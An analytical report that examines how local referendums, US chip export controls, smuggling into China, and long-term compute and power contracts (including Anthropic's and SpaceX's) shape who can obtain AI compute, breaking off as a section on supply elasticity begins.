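Port Washington, a Milwaukee suburb, held the first US referendum against data centers in April 2026. Voters backed restrictions on future projects by about two to one, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). The vote did not affect the Vantage campus already planned for the city.

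On 3 November, voters in ten states considered about 40 more local measures. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters sided against data centers and that residents, not officials, had started more than half of the measures. Counts vary. Fortune's total, quoted in Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026), is 45. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counts 47 for the year up to 13 November, 46 of which limited development.

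The measures listed by Whalen (2026) in *Voters across the country reject data centers* range from outright bans to non-binding advisory questions, and include temporary moratoria, limits on energy use, and rules requiring a public vote before construction. The total is therefore a better measure of how unpopular data centers are than of how much land is now closed to them.

Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, was the exception. Its voters rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 to 105. The new rules would not have applied to the multibillion-dollar Applied Digital site, which the council had already approved. The mayor, who opposed the rules, objected to treating the result as simply a vote on data centers (Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

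The industry won a second time on 1 December in Clarksville, Arkansas, where Serverfarm is building a $6.6 billion data center. Voters let the city issue up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds for the project (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). With such bonds, a city typically takes formal ownership of the property and leases it back to the company, which repays the bonds and makes an agreed payment in place of property tax. Rejecting the bonds would have made the project more expensive but would not have directly stopped it. Two votes remain this month. On 8 December, Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium, and a week later Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on sites of 25 megawatts or more.

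### Whether money can win approval

Data centers earn enough that their owners could easily pay their neighbors generously. In Wrightstown, Wisconsin, executives from the developer Cloverleaf answered residents' questions at a public meeting in May, but 87% of the village's 1,184 voters still voted no on a data center ballot question, according to NBC 26. Giving each voter $10,000 would cost about $12 million, which a 100-megawatt site earning $1.75 billion a year takes in every two and a half days. But paying people for their votes is a crime, so the developer can only offer things to the community as a whole, such as tax revenue, a fire station or a promise about electricity bills.

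A developer overcame local opposition in Saline Township, Michigan, with an offer of money and a lawsuit. In September 2025 the township board refused to rezone farmland for a 1.4-gigawatt data center campus that Related Digital wanted to build for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township, which has about 2,300 residents, settled in October. The developer accepted restrictions on the site and agreed to pay about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund. In December the state's utility regulator approved the power contracts, with conditions meant to keep the site's costs off other customers' bills.

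At the rents used earlier, a campus that size would earn $14 million in about five hours. The township may well have settled for far less than the site was worth to the developer because it also faced an expensive case that it could lose. Money paid for both the settlement and the lawyers, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

In Festus, Missouri, supporters promised tax revenue from a proposed AI data center, but many residents thought the process was secretive and ignored the environmental risks. KSST's *For Some City Councils, A Vote for Data Centers Means Getting Voted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 voters removed all four council members who had supported it. Councils elsewhere can see the same risk. Tax revenue for the town does little for an official who expects to lose office over the project, and people living beside the site would still have the noise.

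Timing also seems to matter. *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (Platt, 2026) reports that opposition in Clarksville began only after workers had started clearing trees. A developer that gets its approvals quietly may face less resistance at first. But secrecy is now one of the things that anger residents, and several states are restricting the nondisclosure agreements developers ask local officials to sign.

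### Whether blocked projects move elsewhere

If a developer who is refused in one county can build the same data center in the next, local opposition affects where data centers are built more than how much is built in total. Three cases from 2025 show how this can happen.

- Tucson, Arizona: The city council unanimously refused in August 2025 to annex the site of Project Blue, which would have given it city water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, kept the site under county rules and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. State regulators approved its power contract four months after the refusal.
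- Caledonia, Wisconsin: Microsoft dropped a 244-acre plan in October 2025 after residents objected. In January 2026 the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant, where Microsoft already had a campus, approved 15 more buildings for it.
- St. Charles, Missouri: The developer CRG withdrew its plan in August 2025, and the city passed a one-year moratorium. Within months CRG was proposing a data center about 40 miles away in Festus, where the council members who supported it then lost their seats.

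In all three cases, the developer had another way to proceed within about four months. Microsoft might have expanded in Mount Pleasant anyway, so only Tucson and St. Charles clearly show a developer adapting to a refusal. These developers were also large and experienced, and a newcomer with one site and one set of permits would have lost more.

Moving a project elsewhere may get harder as opposition spreads. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, paused development because developers had approached its neighbors. The towns most likely to receive a displaced project have also just watched the fight over it. Developers can go abroad, but Data Center Watch now tracks similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

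Comparing the amount blocked with the amount built requires converting dollars into gigawatts. The Janesville proposal works out at $10 billion per gigawatt, which can cover little beyond the buildings and power equipment, since the chips alone would cost about twice as much. With chips, servers and networks included, a gigawatt costs closer to $40 billion. The $130 billion from the first quarter of 2026 therefore represents 3 to 13 gigawatts. Companies built somewhat more than 5 gigawatts worldwide in all of 2025, based on a Sightline Climate estimate that the 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 were nearly triple the 2025 total (Latitude Media (2026)).

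Opponents may thus have blocked or delayed more capacity in three months than the world built in a year. But many of those projects would have failed for other reasons, and some were duplicates like those that fill the grid queues. Construction continued to grow despite the opposition. The property company CBRE found record building in the first half of 2026, with capacity in the main American markets reaching 10.9 gigawatts (Vincent, 2026). Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest place to build. CBRE lists local approvals, along with power and fiber connections, as a constraint on where companies can build. Only 1.4% of the capacity in those markets, or about 150 megawatts, was vacant, so a developer who is denied local approval will rarely find a large finished building to rent instead.

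## Where does the law forbid the purchase of compute?

Export law is harder to get around than local limits on building. A developer that loses a vote in one county can often build in the next, but American export controls still apply after AI chips cross borders, and they depend on who ultimately owns the buyer. Malaysia's utility, for example, can connect a new data center in about a year, but since November 2026 companies from outside the United States have needed an American license to bring advanced chips there.

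The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of these rules. The rules require the seller to get a licence, which BIS can refuse, and rarely ban a sale outright.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence to export a data center chip to certain destinations if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A second test, based on performance for a given chip area, covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine.

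The restrictions also depend on the destination. BIS places countries under an American arms embargo in Country Group D:5. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The chip rules add Macau and depend on a buyer's ultimate parent company as well as its address, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

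BIS reviews each licence application under one of two policies. It refuses nearly all applications that face a presumption of denial, but a seller has a real chance under case-by-case review. Separate end-use rules cover what the buyer will do with the chips. They apply if the seller knows of a forbidden use or is aware that one is highly probable.

American law can restrict sales of many foreign goods made with American technology or tools, including nearly every advanced AI chip. A Singaporean dealer who sells a Taiwanese AI server to a buyer in Jakarta may therefore need permission from the US government, even if no American takes part in the sale.

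### From the first controls to the H200

BIS introduced the controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below the limits. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The US government required licences for that chip too in April 2025, but relented in July. By then China had begun to discourage its companies from buying the H20, and it later restricted imports, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes. A legal purchase can therefore need the consent of two governments. The Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in its last days, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

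In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, but Blackwell chips exceed them.

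The seller must also show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American customers. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the shipments of that product to American users. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test each batch, and the buyer has to prevent unauthorized users from accessing the chips remotely. The same week, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips, which the government collects when they pass through the country for testing.

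Few H200s seem to have reached China this way, at least at first. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the US government had approved small quantities, but that Nvidia had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in. In early December, dealers in Shenzhen said that customers who could not find newer chips were turning to black-market H200s, H100s and even A100s (方, 2026, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*). These buyers would have little reason to do so if legal H200s were plentiful.

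### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used more than 2,000 B200s in a Norwegian data center run by the British neocloud Nscale. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

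The government closed most of this route on 19 November with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if it knows the site will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

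"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, or 330 B200s at roughly 36,000 TPP each. ByteDance's chips in Norway would exceed the limit about six times over. A Chinese startup can still legally rent up to the limit, which is enough to serve many customers or train a modest model. Renting 760 H100s for a year costs about $18 million at the October price of $2.74 an hour each.

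The rule counts chips across data centers that work as one system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between them. It also covers chips that are already installed. A data center that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold years after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster warns that the government makes contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, so an operator that has since stopped them may still face legal trouble.

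The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products for shoppers or videos for social media users. ByteDance runs some of the largest. Its Norwegian cluster might qualify if it is used only for this work, but the same chips can also train language models, and an outsider would find it hard to tell how they are being used.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will end up elsewhere. Officials can add more countries. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they meet monthly reporting requirements (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A local neocloud in Malaysia may therefore have to wait for a licence that Microsoft does not need there.

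| Buyer | What it wants | American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in China | H200s or weaker controlled chips | licence, case-by-case review with conditions |
| Chinese company in China | Blackwell chips | licence, presumption of denial |
| Chinese subsidiary elsewhere | any advanced chips | licence, presumption of denial |
| Chinese company renting abroad | more than 12 million TPP | licence for the data center's supply, unless it runs only recommender systems |
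| Malaysian company in Malaysia | any advanced chips | licence |
| American company in Malaysia | any advanced chips | no licence, but monthly reports |
| German company in Germany | any advanced chips | no licence, unless the site will serve Chinese companies above the threshold |

A restricted company might try to design its own chip and pay TSMC to make it. Chip factories must already presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer comes from a country subject to the licence requirement.

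Only two weeks of evidence existed by early December. B300 rents in China had risen nearly 10% since mid-November, while American rents had fallen about 7% since October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. (The higher B300 prices quoted earlier come from a different index.) *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for resale and that one seller, GPU Mart, attributed the surge to the rule. Some of the chips may have come from data centers that expected to lose Chinese tenants.

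The rule can't explain all of the change. Nvidia had already set its cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers earlier in November, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

### How many chips reach China anyway

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so a fairly open resale market has developed there. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached the country in breach of American controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the number was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

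Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways. It first collected allegations in indictments and news reports that about 282,000 H100-equivalents had left the legal supply chain. It reduced this figure to account for false reports and shipments that may never have arrived, then scaled it up, assuming that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The resulting median was 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, giving a median of 700,000. The final estimate is a weighted blend of the two.

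The first method's result depends heavily on the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. Epoch AI based the rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives its likely range as 10–80% in one place and 10–60% in another. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, the estimated total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and just under 190,000 at 80%.

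Two cases also account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through an intermediary that was sending the servers to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but it alleges that most of the intermediary's orders went there. In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is suspicious, but the missing chips may not be in China.

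The two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring. But dealers may have sold many of the chips in the Super Micro case, so the evidence for the two methods may overlap. Combining the results also produces a narrower range than either method does alone, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent.

Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from an earlier estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended their estimate to 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

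| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumes more of the smuggled chips were recent models. Each estimate builds on the one before, so their agreement is little reason to trust them more. But even the low end of Epoch AI's range is far more chips than would fit in a few suitcases.

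### What restricted buyers pay

Restricted buyers paid more for computing power even when they stayed within the law. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban, according to Epoch AI, and got the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, when an actual H100 cost around $30,000. The comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because its fast memory made it better at running trained models than its computing power suggests.

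Black-market prices through 2025 were typically 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged, then rose steeply. An eight-chip B300 server cost about 4 million yuan (nearly $600,000) at the end of 2025, and its price had more than doubled by June 2026, according to TechNews, a Taiwanese site relaying the Financial Times. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that even A100 servers, a design from 2020, tripled in price to as much as $82,000.

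By late November, dealers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). A week later the quoted price was about $3 million, but dealers said they had none left. At $3 million a server, $100 million buys 267 chips, compared with 1,333 at the American price of about $600,000. Spread over three years of constant use, the $3 million server costs about $14 per chip-hour, excluding electricity and the building. That is roughly twice what an American customer pays to rent the same chip with everything included.

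Restricted buyers also wait longer. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, but its Chinese customers had no realistic chance of a licence until January 2026, when American companies were already installing Blackwell chips. Trump has said he may allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once a newer generation is out. At the growth rate used earlier, a two-year delay would cut a purchase's share of the world's AI chips by about six-sevenths.

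### A tax or a cap

If the controls work like a tax, a restricted buyer can get as much compute as it wants by paying more, but if they work like a cap, the quantity is limited and extra money mainly drives up the price.

The black market of 2024 and 2025 fits the idea of a tax. In Epoch AI's central estimates, smuggled computing power tripled between those years while buyers paid a premium of 50–100%, which a rich company could absorb. Ferreira's account also suggests that chips were easy to find for anyone in Shenzhen who knew whom to ask. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued in 2025 that the controls had failed because they pushed Chinese companies toward domestic chips. If those chips are a workable substitute, the controls raise the cost of computing without setting a firm limit. Huang had a financial interest in the argument, since Nvidia had lost billions of dollars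 in sales, but his prediction about substitution has held up fairly well. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting the millions of chips that future models would need, though he accepted that some chips had probably been smuggled. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so he has an interest in the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is a more persuasive witness. He said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the obstacle was the ban on advanced chips.

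In 2026 the controls looked much more like a cap on supply. If higher prices had drawn in enough extra chips, the Chinese price would not have risen from less than double the American price to more than five times it, and dealers would probably still have had stock. The worldwide memory shortage raised server prices everywhere, but it can't explain why the gap between Chinese and American prices widened. Arrests and tighter checks are a likelier cause, which suggests that how well the controls work depends heavily on enforcement.

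Whether a buyer can get around the ban also depends on the size of the order. A buyer who wants one server can pay the premium and probably get it. Large orders are harder to hide. One broker described a $120 million order that was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. The alleged Super Micro scheme, the largest known, moved about 80,000 chips before prosecutors brought charges. The $100 billion purchase considered earlier would buy 6.25 million H100-equivalents, more than nine times Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025.

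## What do sellers demand besides money?

A buyer that can legally purchase chips and electricity still needs a willing seller. Sellers will fill a small order for almost any paying customer, but for a large one they want a customer that will still be paying in five or ten years, and they want a binding contract before they start to build.

### Why large deals run for years

Data center owners borrow much of what they spend. Suppose a 100-megawatt site costs $4 billion including chips, and the owner borrows 80% of that at 9% interest, repaid over five years. Loan payments would be about $820 million a year. If electricity, staff, repairs and taxes cost another $400 million a year, the site would have to bring in $1.22 billion a year to cover its bills, or about $2.09 per chip-hour at the earlier ratio of chips to power.

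At $3 per chip-hour the site earns $1.75 billion, which is comfortable. At the October 2025 price of $1.70, it would fall about $230 million a year short. No lender knows what chips will rent for in 2029. A five-year contract at a fixed price removes that uncertainty, but the tenant might still stop paying, so lenders study the tenant's finances as closely as the owner's. Elon Musk has argued that debt markets are almost closed to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). Musk was promoting SpaceX over the neoclouds, which have little other income, and may have exaggerated, but a neocloud's loans do depend on who its tenants are.

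The usual contract terms protect the seller and its lenders against losing the tenant. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed amount whether or not it uses it. A prepayment, often 25% for a rented cluster, gives the seller cash before it delivers anything. Collateral is money or property the seller can keep if the buyer defaults. It commonly takes the form of a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay in the buyer's place.

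A parent guarantee matters because companies often sign through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. With the guarantee, the parent has to pay if the subsidiary fails. A young company without a rich parent may need to find a guarantor elsewhere. In August 2025 the neocloud Fluidstack leased data center space in New York State from TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner, and Google agreed to back $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations. In return, Google received the right to buy about 14% of TeraWulf. In a similar deal that bankers were arranging in June 2026, investors would lend about $36 billion to a company created to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, would cover some of the losses of the lenders holding the safest debt if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected.

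Termination fees compensate one side when the other leaves early, and sometimes the seller pays them. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply computing power to the software company Cursor and gained an option to buy the company. SpaceX would have had to pay $10 billion in fees if it dropped the option.

Many contracts also forbid the buyer to resell capacity without consent. Sellers don't want their customers to undercut them, and export law gives them reason to care who ends up using the chips. This restriction makes a long contract riskier for the buyer, who can't freely resell capacity it no longer needs.

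### $276 billion, used or not

Anthropic disclosed its commitments on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Companies are legally liable for false statements in these filings, so the filings are better evidence than announcements. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms. For Google, the table uses the higher minimum from an amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

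| Supplier | Minimum payment | Contract runs to |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

Anthropic owes these sums "regardless of actual usage". If it had bought only $80 billion of computing from Amazon by April 2036, it would still owe the remaining $30 billion, subject to some adjustments. It can end a contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it can also drop capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Payments fall due as suppliers deliver capacity, so Anthropic pays later if a data center is late.

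The press has reported larger totals, which measure different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing, but this includes the full value of SpaceX contracts that Anthropic can leave early. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the highest figure, which also includes leases and other purchases. About $70.7 billion of that total is due in the twelve months after September 2026.

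Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $46 billion a year at that pace, so it can meet those bills only by growing quickly or by drawing on investors' money. In June, its own customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, far less than the $276 billion that Anthropic must pay the three clouds. Businesses that pay by use supply about 80% of its revenue, and many can cut back or leave with little notice. Anthropic has begun to seek take-or-pay contracts too, by offering discounts to customers who accept fixed minimums.

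The suppliers also help Anthropic pay them. In 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares and Amazon about $5 billion. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Broadcom may finance another $42 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers compete with it, could learn about its plans from its orders, and might put their own need for chips first.

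A newcomer with the same amount of cash would therefore be bidding against a customer that the sellers partly own. The sellers might still sell to the newcomer, but they would have less reason to favor it when chips ran short.

### Renting a rival's data center

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are much looser. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 in Memphis and part of the newer Colossus 2. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity builds up. The full price works out at about $5.27 per chip-hour. After the first three months, either company can leave on 90 days' notice.

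By October the two companies had enlarged the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares both companies' filings and finds that the price rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029. But the fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which the 90-day rule applies again. Even if Anthropic paid the full rate from December until the end of June, it would spend about $22 billion, less than a fifth of that total.

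Google signed a similar lease in June. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) puts the rent at $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, and Google could cancel if SpaceX failed to provide the chips by the end of September. The lease covers roughly 110,000 chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026). That works out to about $11.46 per chip-hour, more than twice Anthropic's original rate, probably because Colossus 1 contains many older chips. In September SpaceX signed another customer, which it did not name, at $1.11 billion a month from 1 December, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026).

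SpaceX trains its own AI models, so it could have kept Colossus 1 instead of renting it to Anthropic. SpaceX's prospectus called the deal a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Bloomberg gave a less flattering explanation, which Constantin (2026) relays in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. SpaceX had tried to link Colossus 1 with two other campuses more than ten miles away to work on its Grok models, but data took too long to travel between them. Colossus 1 also had an aging network and a mix of chip generations, whereas the newer sites used only Blackwell.

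The two explanations are compatible, since a company leaves capacity unused if its engineers can't make it work well. The same faults would have mattered less to Anthropic, because it planned to use the chips mainly to run finished models for its subscribers, and slow links hardly affect that work. Much of the enormous capacity that came onto the market was therefore suited to less demanding computing.

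Still, a buyer could expect to have several hundred thousand chips at work within about two months, while a new site of that size would have needed years just to get power. The deal moved existing chips from one user to another and added none. SpaceX had already obtained the building, the turbines and the grid connection, and had accepted the lawsuits that came with them.

The buyer's identity also mattered. A tenant that missed three monthly payments at the December rate would cost SpaceX $9.3 billion. SpaceX was also about to go public, and Parekh credits the rent from Anthropic and Google with making the share sale possible. An unknown company might have obtained the chips by paying in full upfront, but it could not have reassured SpaceX's future shareholders in the same way.

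Short notice puts both sides at risk. Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter and could leave by the summer. SpaceX told the American securities regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity, given the shortage, but its reported price cuts in November make that less certain. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the leases would not continue past the middle of 2027, while Musk maintained that Anthropic wanted to rent much more.

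For a buyer, the greater danger is that the owner will want its chips back. Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and the company's prospectus says it may return the capacity to its own projects. So $3.1 billion a month buys a lot of computing power quickly, but after March 2027 the buyer can count on keeping it for only 90 days at a time.

### Contracts for electricity

Power plants last longer than chips, and their contracts are longer too. In a power purchase agreement, a customer agrees to buy a plant's output at set prices, often for 10 to 20 years. Microsoft signed a 20-year agreement in September 2024 with Constellation, the owner of a closed 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Constellation expected to spend about $1.6 billion restarting the reactor, and would have taken a large risk without a buyer for the electricity.

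The seller's risk grows when market prices fall. Suppose a customer agrees to buy a steady 500 megawatts for 15 years at $80 per megawatt-hour, and the market price then drops to $50. The customer is overpaying by about $131 million a year and would gain by walking away. The plant's lenders therefore want a customer with a strong credit rating, a parent guarantee or a large letter of credit.

Many such agreements are purely financial and don't bring power to a particular building. The plant sells its electricity to the grid, and the two sides settle the difference between the agreed price and the market price in cash. A developer who signs one for a wind farm in Texas could still wait years for a substation in Virginia.

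To receive electricity at the site, most data centers also sign a contract with the local utility under a tariff, a published set of regulator-approved prices and conditions. Ordinary tariffs let a business close its account at short notice. If a data center did that, other customers could have to pay for the lines and power plants the utility had built for it. Several states have therefore approved special tariffs for large loads.

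In February 2025, Indiana's regulator approved a large-load tariff for Indiana Michigan Power that applies to new sites of at least 70 megawatts. The table shows the terms for a 500-megawatt site, assuming a charge of $20 a month for each kilowatt of demand, with fuel billed separately.

| Term | Rule | For 500 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payment | at least 80% of the contracted demand | 400,000 kilowatts × $20 = $8 million a month |
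| Contract length | 12 years, after up to 5 years of building up demand | at least $1.15 billion over the 12 years |
| Collateral | about 24 months of the highest expected bill, without fuel | 24 × $10 million = $240 million |

A site that used only half of its contracted power would still pay for 80% of it, and one that left early would owe an exit fee. Customers with high credit ratings and plenty of cash don't have to post collateral.

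These amounts are small for a data center full of rented chips. At $3 per chip-hour, 500 megawatts would earn about $8.8 billion a year, enough to cover the yearly minimum of $96 million in four days and the $240 million in collateral in ten. But a speculator with an option on some farmland, no tenant and no credit rating would have to find the $240 million before earning anything.

Ohio offers some evidence that such terms deter speculators. In July 2025 its regulator ordered new data centers above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years. Connection requests there soon fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some serious projects may have left for other states, but much of the drop probably came from duplicate or speculative requests. Removing those should shorten the queue for buyers who can commit.

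### Who gets to be a customer

Sellers also want to know who the buyer is, whether it can pay and what it plans to do. How closely they check depends on the size of the order. The table shows what American providers typically do, though practice varies a good deal.

| Order | What the seller asks for | Who is turned away |
|---|---|---|
| One server by the hour | a valid card, an email address and often a phone number | people in sanctioned countries, cards that fail fraud checks |
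| Dozens of chips on demand | an account with a payment record, and a stated purpose | new accounts with no history |
| 1,000 chips for a year | a registered company, its owners, its accounts and an advance payment | shell companies, startups without funding |
| 50,000 chips for several years | audited accounts, a strong credit rating or a guarantor, approval by the board | nearly everyone |

For the smallest purchases, cloud providers rely heavily on the checks already done by the bank that issued the customer's card. Large providers also set quotas. A new account's quota for powerful AI chips is often zero, and the customer has to request an increase and explain what the chips are for. Providers introduced these limits largely because thieves used stolen cards to mine cryptocurrency and left them with the unpaid bills. Smaller marketplaces tend to ask fewer questions.

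Providers at this level have only weak checks on what customers plan to do with the compute. A customer accepts terms that forbid uses such as cyberattacks, but the provider usually can't tell from an application whether the stated purpose is true. It acts later, if it notices suspicious traffic or receives a complaint. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, but it had not adopted the rule by the end of 2025.

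When a customer wants a contract for a thousand chips, a salesperson calls, and lawyers ask who owns the company and who has authority to sign. American sellers screen the names against sanctions lists because they can be penalized even for an accidental sale. Since November 2026 they have had another reason to trace a customer's owners, because renting more than about 760 H100s to a Chinese-owned company can put the supplier's own chip purchases at risk.

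Cash can replace a credit history to some extent. A startup that pays a full year's $24 million in advance for 1,000 H100s can't default, and a neocloud short of money might prefer it to an older company that pays monthly. The startup then takes the risk that the neocloud fails before delivering. Larger orders are harder to pay for in advance, and very few companies could pay the $11 billion for five years of 50,000 H200s upfront.

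Sellers also have reason to ask who a buyer is, even one who pays in full. Banks have to look into large transfers of unclear origin, and a seller that accepts stolen money may have to give it back. The largest contracts also become public when either side sells shares, as Anthropic's and SpaceX's did. A buyer that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips in one place could therefore hardly stay anonymous, though one that wanted eight easily could.

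## How much does supply grow when buyers pay more?

Even a customer whom every seller trusts can get more chips, turbines or electricity only if somebody else goes without or producers make more. Economists measure how producers respond to price with the supply elasticity:

supply elasticity = percentage change in quantity supplied ÷ percentage change in price

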